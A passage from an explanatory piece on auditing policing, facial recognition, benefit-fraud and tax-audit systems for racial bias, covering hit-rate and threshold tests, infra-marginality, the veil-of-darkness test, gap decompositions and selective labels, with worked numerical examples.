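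An obvious fix is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth in many districts, but the model often put them in the wrong places within the district, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets had the unreported crimes.

It is hard to guess which groups uneven crime reporting will affect, or how. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. Black neighbourhoods might therefore get extra patrols in cities where their residents call the police more often, but too few in cities where distrust of the police discourages reporting.

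### When the audit uses the same records

Unequal arrest rates can distort an audit of the software as well as the software's output. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) examines four tools that score people, not places, on their risk of reoffending. It uses arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to compare Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest histories. The Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range, which looks like a modest model bias.

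But a similar arrest history doesn't imply similar behaviour. If police make an arrest for one in five offences by members of one group and one in ten by members of another, two arrests correspond to about ten offences for someone in the first group and twenty for someone in the second. A tool that gave both people the same score would look fair in a comparison based on arrests. Zilka and colleagues used national surveys to estimate offences that had not led to arrest, then matched people on estimated offending instead of arrests. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

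Those figures are rough, because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one county and had to simulate who had committed the unrecorded offences.

### Recent evidence from Baltimore and Britain

Place-based prediction has spread beyond PredPol. In 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to predict where crime would occur. Baltimore's police began using such tools around 2018.

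In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a high density of past crimes. They ran the comparison in eight settings, with different numbers of officers, types of crime and sources of new records.

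PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime. Returning to the older method would therefore not have removed the disparity, and might have increased it. But PredPol spread its patrols less evenly across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, while a hot-spot map based on a year of records did so in only three.

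The choice of records changed the direction of the bias. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time when Semsar and colleagues used only records of aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when they used records of all crimes. They conclude that the data and the model both matter.

Semsar and colleagues also discuss a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues that blamed the model, because PredPol produced distinct hot spots even from random, evenly spread crime. The hot spots disappeared when Chapman's team removed the feedback. Semsar's team suggests that the real cause may have been the limited number of patrols, since police went only to the ten highest-ranked areas. This cut-off is a kind of threshold, so it counts as part of the model. The eleventh area gets no patrol even if its score is almost the same as the tenth's, so a tiny difference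 in the records can determine which of the two is patrolled.

Neither the Baltimore simulation nor the Los Angeles trial can detect uneven crime reporting like Bogotá's. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, and when it includes reports from residents, it assumes that they report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood. It can still compare what different software does with the records.

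*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) describes software that examines the crime records themselves. Using no other data, it groups areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and checks whether each area's reporting is consistent with the rest of its group. The paper warns that a mismatch is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records. The method could also overlook a problem that similar areas share, such as a reluctance to call the police in all of a city's poorest districts. A victim survey could reveal that, but few are detailed enough. The American survey covers about 95,000 households and gives reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

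## What do hit rates show about searches, and when do they mislead?

Every benchmark for how often police should search each group is open to dispute, and crime records are a poor guide. Hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband, seem to avoid both problems because they require only a record of searches and what officers found. If officers find contraband on 30% of the white drivers they search but only 20% of the Black drivers, this is often because they search Black drivers on weaker evidence. But hit rates can also differ when officers apply the same standard to everyone, and a double standard doesn't always produce a difference.

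### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker introduced this *outcome test* in work published in 1957 and 1993. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) explains it with bank loans. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably been turning away Black applicants it would have accepted if they had been white. A search is a burden rather than a benefit, so the warning sign for searches is a low success rate instead.

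Suppose an officer estimates the probability R that a driver is carrying contraband, and searches the driver if R is at least t<sub>g</sub>, the threshold for the driver's group g. Discrimination, in Becker's sense, means that t<sub>g</sub> differs between groups. An auditor cannot see R or the thresholds, and tries to infer them from the results of the searches.

This definition is narrow. If Black drivers carried drugs more often, an officer who searched them more often for that reason would pass the test, as long as the officer searched everyone above the same level of risk. Police in England and Wales are not allowed to treat race by itself as grounds for suspicion, so a force there could pass Becker's test and still break its own rules.

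### Highway searches in Maryland

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) turned Becker's idea into a formal model and applied it to 1,590 vehicle searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland. African Americans made up about 18% of drivers on that road and 63% of the drivers police searched. Officers found drugs on 34% of the African Americans they searched and 32% of the white drivers. The researchers concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against African Americans.

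The argument assumes that drivers and police react to each other. Let P be the share of drivers carrying drugs among those who look alike to an officer. The officer gains 1 from a successful search and gives up t on every search, so searching these drivers is worthwhile only if P is greater than t. A driver carrying drugs gains v if police don't search the car and loses j if they do. If the chance of a search is γ, carrying drugs is worthwhile only if (1 − γ)v is greater than γj.

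If more than a share t of these drivers carried drugs, police would search them all, and the drivers would stop carrying. If fewer did, police would leave them alone and carrying would become worthwhile again. The only stable point is where neither side gains by changing:

$$P = t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{v}{v+j}$$

Suppose carrying drugs is worth 100 to drivers in one group and 300 to drivers in another, and the penalty for getting caught is 900 and 700 respectively. Police will search 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, but find drugs equally often in both, because the hit rate P depends only on t, the officer's cost of searching. A prejudiced officer acts as if searching Black drivers had a lower cost, which lowers t for them and so lowers their hit rate. Knowles and colleagues could therefore look only at hit rates, since a large gap in search rates was not in itself evidence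 of prejudice. The auditor doesn't need to know what the officers saw, because every type of driver has the same hit rate at the stable point.

Even if the model is right, the result is uncertain, because with this many searches chance alone could shift the two-point gap by about five points either way. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which by the same reasoning does suggest prejudice, but it comes from fewer than 100 searches. The result also depends on what officers want. Knowles and colleagues report that if officers care only about finding large amounts of drugs, the same data suggest bias against white drivers.

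### Similar find rates in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales search Black people far more often than white people, but searches of both groups succeed at similar rates. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) reports this for the year to March 2025, when police carried out 528,582 searches.

| | Searches per resident, relative to white people | Officers found something | Outcome linked to the reason for the search | Arrest |
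|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.6 | 30.1% | 24.8% | 13.6% |
| Black | 4.9 | 29.9% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Mixed or other | 1.8 | 31.9% | 25.8% | 17.3% |
| White | 1 | 28.4% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

By the reasoning of Knowles and colleagues, the find rates show no sign of prejudice against Black people, because officers find something on them slightly more often than on white people. With roughly 80,000 searches of Black people in the data, that gap of 1.5 percentage points is not due to chance, but it disappears when only outcomes linked to the reason for the search are counted. Linked outcomes suit the outcome test better, because an officer who looks for a knife and finds cannabis has not confirmed the suspicion that justified the search.

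Arrests are the worst of the three measures, because the officer decides whether to make one. If officers arrested Black people but only warned white people for the same amount of cannabis, searches of Black people would appear more productive. Asian people have a higher find rate than white people but a lower arrest rate, so the direction of the gap depends on the measure.

National averages also mix different kinds of search. About 29% of drug searches had a linked outcome, against 12% of searches for offensive weapons. Police searched Black people at 4.6 times the white rate for drugs and 7.2 times for weapons, so weapons searches, which succeed less often, make up a larger share of searches of Black people than of white people. This lowers the average hit rate for Black people even if officers apply the same standard for each kind of search.

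Geography may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. About 57% of searches of Black people took place under the Metropolitan Police, compared with 13% of searches of white people. If London has a higher hit rate than other forces, this raises the national hit rate for Black people relative to the rate for white people. In the table below, the first two rows are invented and the third is real.

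| Find rate | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| All other forces | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| England and Wales | 29.9% | 28.4% |

Officers in this example find something less often on Black people both in London and elsewhere, yet the national figures show the opposite. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. London's find rate does seem high. The Metropolitan Police's *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons* puts it at 36% for July 2026, the force's highest ever, although the campaign group StopWatch asks in *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* (2026) what that rate counts. An auditor should therefore compare groups within each force and each type of search before drawing conclusions from the national rates.

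The written grounds for a search give some evidence of what the officer knew beforehand, which a hit rate does not. MOPAC's *Largest-ever research project on police use of Stop and Search* (2026) announces a study by the London mayor's policing office and King's College London of more than 150,000 records of searches from 2023. The recorded grounds were vaguer for Black Londoners than for white Londoners. Vague grounds may reflect weak suspicion or just hasty paperwork.

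### Infra-marginality

A hit rate is an average over everyone officers search, but whether they discriminate depends on the threshold they apply to each group, meaning the weakest case on which they will search someone. Most people they search are above that threshold, and how far above can differ between groups. This is the problem of *infra-marginality*.

Suppose officers search any driver with at least a 20% risk of carrying contraband. Most drivers have a 5% risk, so they aren't searched. The rest have a 60% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B. Officers search all of them, so the hit rates are 60% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who relied on the outcome test would accuse the officers of using a lower threshold for group B, although they used the same one for both groups.

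The error can also go the other way. Suppose every driver officers search in A has a 40% risk. In B, 60% of the drivers they search have a 60% risk and the other 40% have a 10% risk. The hit rate for B is

$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 40\%$$

which is the same as for A. Suppose too that A has plenty of drivers with a 10% risk and that officers wave them through. B then faces a much lower threshold, and two in five of the searches of B are ones that an equally suspicious member of A would have escaped. The outcome test would not detect this, because the very risky drivers in B make up for the pointless searches.

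Neither example could last in the model of Knowles and colleagues. Police would concentrate on the drivers with a 60% risk until those drivers found it too dangerous to carry drugs, and every group's risk would end up the same. So the dispute is largely about whether drivers and police respond to each other that closely. Drivers would need a good idea of how often police search people like them, and Gaebler and Goel note that critics think the evidence contradicts this assumption.

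Dharmapala and Ross point out in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence* that it might fail because police never see many of the people who might offend. In the earlier example, police had to search 30% of the second group to deter its drivers. If patrols saw only 20% of them, carrying drugs would still be worthwhile even if police searched every driver they saw, and the group's hit rate would stay above the officers' threshold. Once they allow for this and for two levels of offence, the Maryland data are as consistent with prejudice against African American men as with no prejudice. Persico and Todd (2008) defended the original approach in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches* with further evidence from Maryland. Hit rates alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about behaviour that the search records don't show.

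### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to estimate the thresholds directly. Their *threshold test* uses two facts about each group in each police department, the share of stopped drivers whom officers search and the share of those searches that succeed:

$$\text{search rate} = \Pr(R \ge t), \qquad \text{hit rate} = E[R \mid R \ge t]$$

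The search rate and hit rate are not enough to determine the threshold. If officers search 5% of a group and 30% of those searches succeed, everyone they search might have a 30% risk, or half might have a 50% risk and half 10%. The researchers therefore assume that risk in each group follows a smooth curve from a particular family, and that the group and the department contribute separately to its shape. They then use a Bayesian model to find the combinations of curves and thresholds that best fit all the departments together.

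They applied this to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Officers there searched about 5% of the Black drivers they stopped and 3% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 29% and 32% of those searches. Although the hit rates were similar, the estimated search thresholds were about 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers, which suggests that officers needed only about half as much suspicion to search a Black driver.

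The method's weak point is the assumed curve. Gaebler and Goel warn that the estimates are sensitive to the form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. Checking whether the model reproduces the observed search and hit rates helps only a little, because a different curve with different thresholds might reproduce them equally well. The method also requires considerable expertise, which *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes as an obstacle to its use by practitioners. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) reduced the computing time from hours to minutes, but this doesn't make the assumptions more reliable.

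### Stops after dark

The threshold test begins with drivers whom police have already stopped, so it can't detect bias in the stops. Grogger and Ridgeway proposed a test for that bias in 2006, in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops From Behind a Veil of Darkness*. Officers can see a driver's race less easily at night, so if they use race to decide whom to stop, the Black share of stops should fall after dark.

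Different people are on the road at noon and at midnight, so the test compares stops at the same time of day. At 7 p.m. it may be light in June and dark in November. Suppose 25 of every 100 drivers stopped around 7 p.m. are Black when it is light, and 20 of every 100 when it is dark. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are then 25/75 in daylight and 20/80 in darkness, a ratio of 1.33. A ratio above 1 suggests that officers stop some Black drivers because they can see the drivers' race.

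Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of profiling when they tried this on traffic stops in Oakland, California. Pierson and colleagues reached a different result in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (2020), using records of nearly 100 million traffic stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. They found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark. The pattern also appeared when they looked only at the weeks around the spring and autumn clock changes, which makes seasonal differences in traffic a less likely explanation. Their analysis of searches suggested that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than they required for white drivers.

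The method needs no separate benchmark because it uses the drivers on the road after dark as the comparison. It assumes that darkness changes what officers can see and little else. Street lighting weakens the test by making race visible at night, and so does officers' use of other clues they can still see in the dark, such as the neighbourhood or the make of car. Both would hide real bias. Broken headlights could also hide it, because police notice them mostly at night, and if Black drivers have older cars on average, stops for faulty lights would raise their share of stops after dark. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that police are even-handed, but a ratio well above 1 is harder to explain without bias, unless Black and white drivers change their driving habits differently after dark.

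### Combining two unreliable tests

Gaebler and Goel's *robust test* makes weaker assumptions than the threshold test and needs only simple arithmetic. It indicates discrimination against a group when police both search that group more often and find contraband on it less often. Either fact alone can mislead. A higher search rate may reflect legitimate factors the auditor can't see, such as evasive behaviour, and a lower hit rate may come from infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel proved that under one condition the two can't both mislead in the same direction.

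The condition is that group B's share of the people at each level of risk, as judged by officers, only rises or only falls as risk increases. For example, if B's share is higher among people judged to have a 10% risk than among those at 5%, it can't be lower at 15% than at 10%. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It implies that one group is riskier than the other, both overall and among people above any given risk threshold.

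To see why this is enough, suppose officers do not hold B to a lower threshold than A. If B is the less risky group, fewer of its members pass the threshold, so officers can't be searching B more often. If B is the riskier group, its members above any common threshold have a higher average risk than A's, and a higher threshold for B would only raise that average, so B's hit rate can't be lower. Therefore, if officers search B more often and have a lower hit rate for B, they must be using a lower threshold for B.

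The first example above shows how the test can fail. If 10% of drivers in A are risky and 15% in B, officers search B more often and have a lower hit rate there, 30% against 60%, even though they use the same threshold for both groups. The condition doesn't hold because, with groups of equal size, B makes up about half of the drivers at a 5% risk, all of those at 30% and none at 60%. Officers are much better at picking out the carriers in A than in B. Gaebler and Goel point out that such a difference can itself be suspicious. American banks used to ignore evidence that individual Black applicants were creditworthy, which gave them an excuse for refusing loans, and a single threshold would not have made that fair.

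They checked the condition on data about loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and it held approximately in all of them. Simulations suggested that the test still works despite violations of the size they observed. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they had to estimate each person's risk from recorded facts, and officers at the roadside also see things they don't record.

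The test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people when applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California. The North Carolina figures also meet both of the test's criteria, which supports the threshold test's result without relying on its curves. The Maryland figures don't meet them, and neither do those from England and Wales, where police search Black people more often but also find something slightly more often when they do. In those cases the test is inconclusive, because officers might be using the same threshold for everyone or a lower one for a group whose risk is higher on average.

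### People whom police never stopped

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo raised a more basic objection in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020). Police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and did not stop. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the Black and white people in the records are not comparable, and an analysis of what happened after the stop can understate discrimination or miss it completely.

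Suppose officers stop white drivers only for serious offences but also stop Black drivers for trivial ones, and that they search Black drivers more readily than white drivers.

| | Stops | Searches | Search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, serious offence | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black, serious offence | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, trivial offence | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All Black drivers | 200 | 50 | 25% |

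Overall, officers search a smaller share of Black drivers than white drivers, because the unnecessary stops added many Black drivers to the records who gave little cause for a search. This hides the discrimination in the searches. An auditor using the robust test would find no discrimination against Black drivers, because the test's first criterion is not met.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) that a researcher can still study one decision at a time, by asking whether race affected the later decision for people who had reached that stage. The researcher can answer this from the records if they contain enough detail that, among people in the same recorded circumstances, race is unrelated to anything else that would have influenced the officer. In the example, this works if the police recorded how serious each offence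 was. Comparing only drivers stopped for serious offences then reveals the discrimination, because officers searched 40% of the Black drivers and 30% of the white drivers.

The reply works for the search decision if the records are that detailed. It doesn't account for discrimination in the stops, which wrongly added a hundred Black drivers to the data in the example. Measuring that discrimination requires evidence from outside the records, such as the comparison of stops in daylight and darkness.

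Some encounters begin with a call from the public rather than with an officer or software. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) compares emergency calls with police stops in two American cities. It attributes the bias against minorities mainly to police action in New York and mainly to the calls in New Orleans. These findings are conditional because the method identifies a source of bias by assuming that other parts of the process are fair. Still, they show why an auditor should record who started each case.

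### Alerts just above the threshold

The operator of a flagging system can log every score along with the threshold, whereas officers don't write down a probability before they search someone. An auditor can then look only at the alerts just above the threshold, which largely removes the problem of infra-marginality. Such borderline cases are much harder to study in human decisions. Arnold and colleagues (2018) did so by using the near-random assignment of decision makers, some of whom were stricter than others.

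Suppose a benefits agency investigates every claim that its fraud model scores at 0.70 or more.

| Score | Group A: alerts | Confirmed fraud | Group B: alerts | Confirmed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.72 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Above 0.72 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 700 | 490 (70%) |
| All alerts | 500 | 200 (40%) | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

Near the threshold, B's claimants face investigation on weaker evidence than A's, since a score of 0.71 means a 20% chance of fraud for B and a 30% chance for A. The overall hit rates suggest the opposite, that the system flags A's claimants too readily. The agency applies one threshold to everyone, so the auditor is now checking whether the same score means the same chance of fraud in both groups, rather than looking for a double standard in the usual sense.

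The main difficulty is finding enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between hit rates of 30% and 20%, an auditor needs about 290 borderline alerts from each group. A benefits agency might collect those in a few weeks. The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition produced only ten false alerts in a year, so a narrow band would contain very few to compare. A wider band has more cases but gradually reintroduces infra-marginality. A narrow band can also miss serious errors, such as the false match in Essex that scored 20 points above the threshold.

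An auditor also has to trust the investigators' findings. If investigators look harder at claims from group B, they will confirm more fraud there, and the score will seem to understate B's risk. Investigators don't normally check claims that score just below the threshold, such as 0.69, so the hit rate there is unknown.

### When the queries cause the gap

A gap near the threshold may still come from the queries instead of the model. In facial recognition, the odds that an alert with score s is correct are

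$$\frac{\text{listed people scanned}}{\text{unlisted people scanned}} \times \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

where f<sub>1</sub>(s) is how often a scan of someone on the list produces a correct match with that score, and f<sub>0</sub>(s) is how often a scan of someone not on the list produces a false match with that score. The first fraction depends on who walks past the camera and who is on the list. The second depends mainly on the model, although a list with more lookalikes raises f<sub>0</sub>.

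A difference in base rates can therefore make hit rates unequal even just above the threshold. Suppose police scan a million faces from each of two groups, A and B, and the list includes 1,000 of the people scanned from A and 4,000 from B. With scores just above the threshold, the model correctly matches 5% of listed people in each group and falsely matches one in 10,000 others. Group A has 50 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, while B has 200 correct and about 100 false, so the hit rates are 33% for A and 67% for B.

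Equal hit rates are also inconclusive. If the model falsely matched members of B four times as often, B would have about 400 false alerts in the band and a hit rate of 33%, the same as A's. The fourfold model bias would not show up in the hit rates because B's higher share of listed people would exactly offset it.

A score that predicts risk, like the one for benefit fraud, should already reflect how common fraud is among similar claims, so a gap in hit rates near the threshold means that the score misstates the risk for at least one group. But the model may not be the cause. If caseworkers submit claims from A only after a tip-off but submit claims from B at random, A's claims will more often be fraudulent at any given score, because the score doesn't account for the tip-offs. An auditor could check for this by repeating the comparison on claims that entered the system automatically.

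The outcome test can also be applied to the people who choose the queries. In South Wales, where officers pick whom to scan with a phone, the force could compare how often scans of white and ethnic minority people return a correct match. If officers scanned ethnic minority people on weaker grounds, those scans might return fewer matches. But a match also requires a photograph in the police database, and most of those come from arrests. Since police there arrest ethnic minority people at a higher rate, even scans made for no good reason would probably match them more often than white people. A better measure of success would be whether the scan confirmed the officer's stated reason for making it, for example that the person was wanted or missing.

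## How can an audit split one gap into a model part and an input part?

An auditor who can run the system can store real queries, resubmit them with one thing changed, and see whether the gap between groups moves. This is more direct than comparing hit rates. If the gap shrinks when only the model changes, the model caused some of it. If nobody has kept the queries, the auditor can make a rougher estimate from each group's alert rates. With either method, the auditor can't tell right alerts from wrong ones unless someone has also checked a sample of the cases the system didn't flag.

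### Running the same queries again

Suppose a police force's facial recognition system wrongly flags members of group A more often than members of group B. The auditor saves a month of queries, the list as it stood each day, the model version and the threshold. The auditor first reruns everything unchanged, which should reproduce the original alerts. If it doesn't, something is missing from the records, such as a software update halfway through the month. The auditor then makes one change at a time.

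| What changes | What stays the same | What a change in the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, list | The difference between the two models |
| List | Queries, model, threshold | The effect of who is on the list |
| Query mix | Model, list, threshold | The effect of whom or what people submit |
| Threshold | Queries, model, list | The effect of the cut-off |

Swapping the model can't reveal a bias that both models share. The auditor also has to set the new model's threshold at a comparable level, for example where it recognises the same share of people on the list. Otherwise a stricter threshold could make the new model look fairer. The National Physical Laboratory made this kind of comparison possible when it reused its 2022 footage for a second police system.

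A substitute list should be as long as the original, since length alone affects false alerts. The auditor can change the query mix or the threshold without a rerun. Giving some queries more weight can make night-time pictures the same share of each group's queries. If the system saved every score, the auditor can also recount the alerts at a new threshold.

Even a perfect replay may not give a single answer. Take the earlier list of 8,000 people from A and 2,000 from B, but suppose the old model confuses two members of A twice in a million comparisons and two members of B once in a million. A new model's rate is one in a million for both groups, and neither model confuses people across groups.

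| | False alerts per 1,000 scans of A | False alerts per 1,000 scans of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, real list | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| New model, real list | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Old model, balanced list | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| New model, balanced list | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Replacing the model removes 8 of the 14 extra false alerts if the auditor does it first, but only 5 if the auditor balances the list first. Both figures are correct. They differ because the model's errors about A produce more false alerts when the list has more entries from A.

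Ratios avoid the problem in this example. A's rate is eight times B's because the model contributes a factor of two and the list a factor of four, in either order. The factors no longer multiply this simply once the model also confuses people from different groups, so it is best to run all four combinations and publish the results.

This method suits tax and benefits agencies much better than police. The agencies keep their returns and claims for years, but police can't run a crowd's faces through the system again once it has deleted them.

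### Splitting the gap by arithmetic

Without a replay, an auditor can use the *Kitagawa–Oaxaca decomposition* (economists often call it Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder), which demographers and economists developed to study gaps in death rates and wages. The auditor sorts queries into types and needs to know only what share of each group's queries falls into each type and how often the system flags that group's queries of each type.

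| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 share of queries | 50% | 20% |
| Type 2 share of queries | 50% | 80% |
| Flag rate, type 1 | 10% | 8% |
| Flag rate, type 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Overall alert rate | 6% | 2.4% |

The gap is 3.6 percentage points. Part of it exists because A has more type 1 queries, which the system flags more often in both groups. The rest exists because the system flags A's queries more often even within a type. Writing p for the shares and r for the flag rates of each type k, the decomposition is

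$$\sum_k (p_{Ak}-p_{Bk})\,\frac{r_{Ak}+r_{Bk}}{2} \;+\; \sum_k (r_{Ak}-r_{Bk})\,\frac{p_{Ak}+p_{Bk}}{2}$$

The first sum is the part of the gap due to the query mix. A's share of type 1 queries is 30 points higher than B's, and the average flag rates are 9% for type 1 and 1.5% for type 2, so the mix accounts for 0.3 × (9 − 1.5) = 2.25 points. The second sum, the part due to flag rates, is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.35 points.

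Taking averages is only a convention. If B had A's query mix but kept its own flag rates, its alert rate would rise by 0.3 × (8 − 1) = 2.1 points. The same change in mix at A's flag rates would add 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4 points. The mix therefore accounts for 58% to 67% of the gap, depending on which flag rates are used, and the data don't determine which figure is right.

That range is harmless here, but it can be much wider. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Suppose B's flag rates were 3% for type 1 and 4% for type 2, with everything else the same. The gap would be 2.2 points. The query mix would account for 2.4 points at A's rates, more than the whole gap, and for −0.3 points at B's rates. An auditor who published only one of those numbers could make the query mix appear to explain either the whole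 gap or none of it.

The two parts also don't correspond exactly to the two biases. Suppose type 1 means night-time pictures. If A's night-time pictures are blurrier than B's, the flag rates will differ within the type, and the decomposition will attribute that difference to the model even though the model treats equally blurred pictures alike. Conversely, a model may flag type 1 queries more often for no good reason, and the decomposition will attribute the resulting gap to the query mix. An auditor therefore has to check whether the types are fine enough and whether the system has good grounds for treating them differently.

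Real queries vary in many features instead of falling into two types. To handle this, the original method assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the outcome, and newer versions relax that assumption. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes one way to extend the method and argues that common alternatives can attribute parts of a gap to the wrong source.

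A related method applies to a model's errors. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that a developer trains on data from West Virginia and then uses in Maryland, where it does worse. Maryland may have different kinds of cases, or the same kinds of cases may turn out differently there. Write P for the old population and Q for the new one, and R<sub>P</sub>(x) and R<sub>Q</sub>(x) for the model's average error on cases with inputs x in each. The method introduces S, a mix of cases that both populations contain, and splits the change in error into three steps:

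$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+\big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big)+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The outer terms change only the mix of inputs. The middle term holds the mix at S and changes the relation between input and outcome. With group B as P, group A as Q and alerts in place of errors, a shared mix of 35% type 1 gives 1.05 + 1.35 + 1.2, the same split as before. A different S would give a different split, so the result still depends on a convention. The advantage is that the middle term compares only cases that both groups have. If B had no type 1 queries, it would have no type 1 flag rate to compare with A's.

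When the method is used for errors, the middle term shows whether the same recorded facts mean different things in the two groups. They must if the model is wrong more often about one group's cases than the other's with the same inputs, because it gives those inputs the same score. To fix that, the developer needs better information about the cases, since changing the query mix won't help.

### The cases nobody checked

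To measure errors, an auditor needs the correct answer for each case, but agencies usually have it only for the cases they investigated. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups. Its system flags 500 claims in each group, and investigators confirm fraud in 200 of those. Both groups then have the same alert rate (5%) and the same hit rate (40%).

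The auditor then draws 500 unflagged claims at random from each group. Investigators find fraud in five of the claims from A and 20 of those from B. At those rates, the 9,500 unflagged claims in each group include about 95 frauds in A and 380 in B. The system therefore catches about 68% of the fraud in A and 34% in B. Investigating only the flagged claims could not have shown this.

A replay has the same weakness, because a new model will flag some claims that the old one let through, and nobody knows whether those alerts would be right. The auditor needs cases that somebody checked regardless of what any model predicted. An agency can randomly select some kinds of case more often than others, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and the auditor weights the results accordingly.

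### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample for research, checking those returns almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used 71,878 of these random audits, alongside about 148 million returns for 2014, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

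The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways that should err in opposite directions.

One way to estimate the racial gap in audit rates is to count a taxpayer with a 60% probability of being Black as six-tenths of a Black taxpayer and four-tenths of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it mixes the two groups. The other way is to fit a straight line relating audit rates to the estimated probability, then compare its values at 0% and 100%. This tends to overstate the gap if, for example, people with distinctively Black names are poorer on average and the IRS audits poorer people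 more.

To check this, Treasury economists matched 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, which include race. Both errors ran in the expected direction. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates:

| | Black taxpayers audited | Others audited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by probability | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 |
| Straight line | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |

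Differences in who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, don't fully explain the racial gap in IRS audits. The IRS audits people who claim the credit more than four times as often as people who don't, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. But among claimants alone, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

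Elzayn and colleagues decomposed the gap using whether a taxpayer claims the credit as the "type". In their data, the convention for choosing which group's claiming rate to use as the weight can change the result substantially. By the lower estimate, audit rates differ by 1.95 percentage points between Black and other claimants. About 32% of Black taxpayers claim the credit, compared with 17% of others. Multiplying the 1.95-point difference by 32% accounts for 0.63 points of the total 0.81-point gap, while multiplying it by 17% accounts for only 0.34 points.

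| Claiming rates used as weights | Gap among claimants | Gap among non-claimants | Difference in claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers' | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Each group's own | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| Other taxpayers' | 41% | 10% | 48% |

With the weights in the last row, the gap arises mainly because more Black taxpayers claim a heavily audited credit, whereas with the other weights it arises mainly from whom the IRS chooses to audit among the claimants. The researchers prefer the weights in the middle row. Across both estimates of race, the choice among claimants accounts for 32% to 83% of the gap, and even 32% is enough to make that choice worth investigating.

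The researchers approximated a replay of audit selection using the claimants among the randomly audited taxpayers, whose true errors were known. They ranked these claimants' returns once by the true error amounts and once by the amounts that a model predicted from information available before an audit. Each time, they selected returns from the top of the ranking until they reached the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants, 1.45%.

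| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Total unpaid tax, true | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
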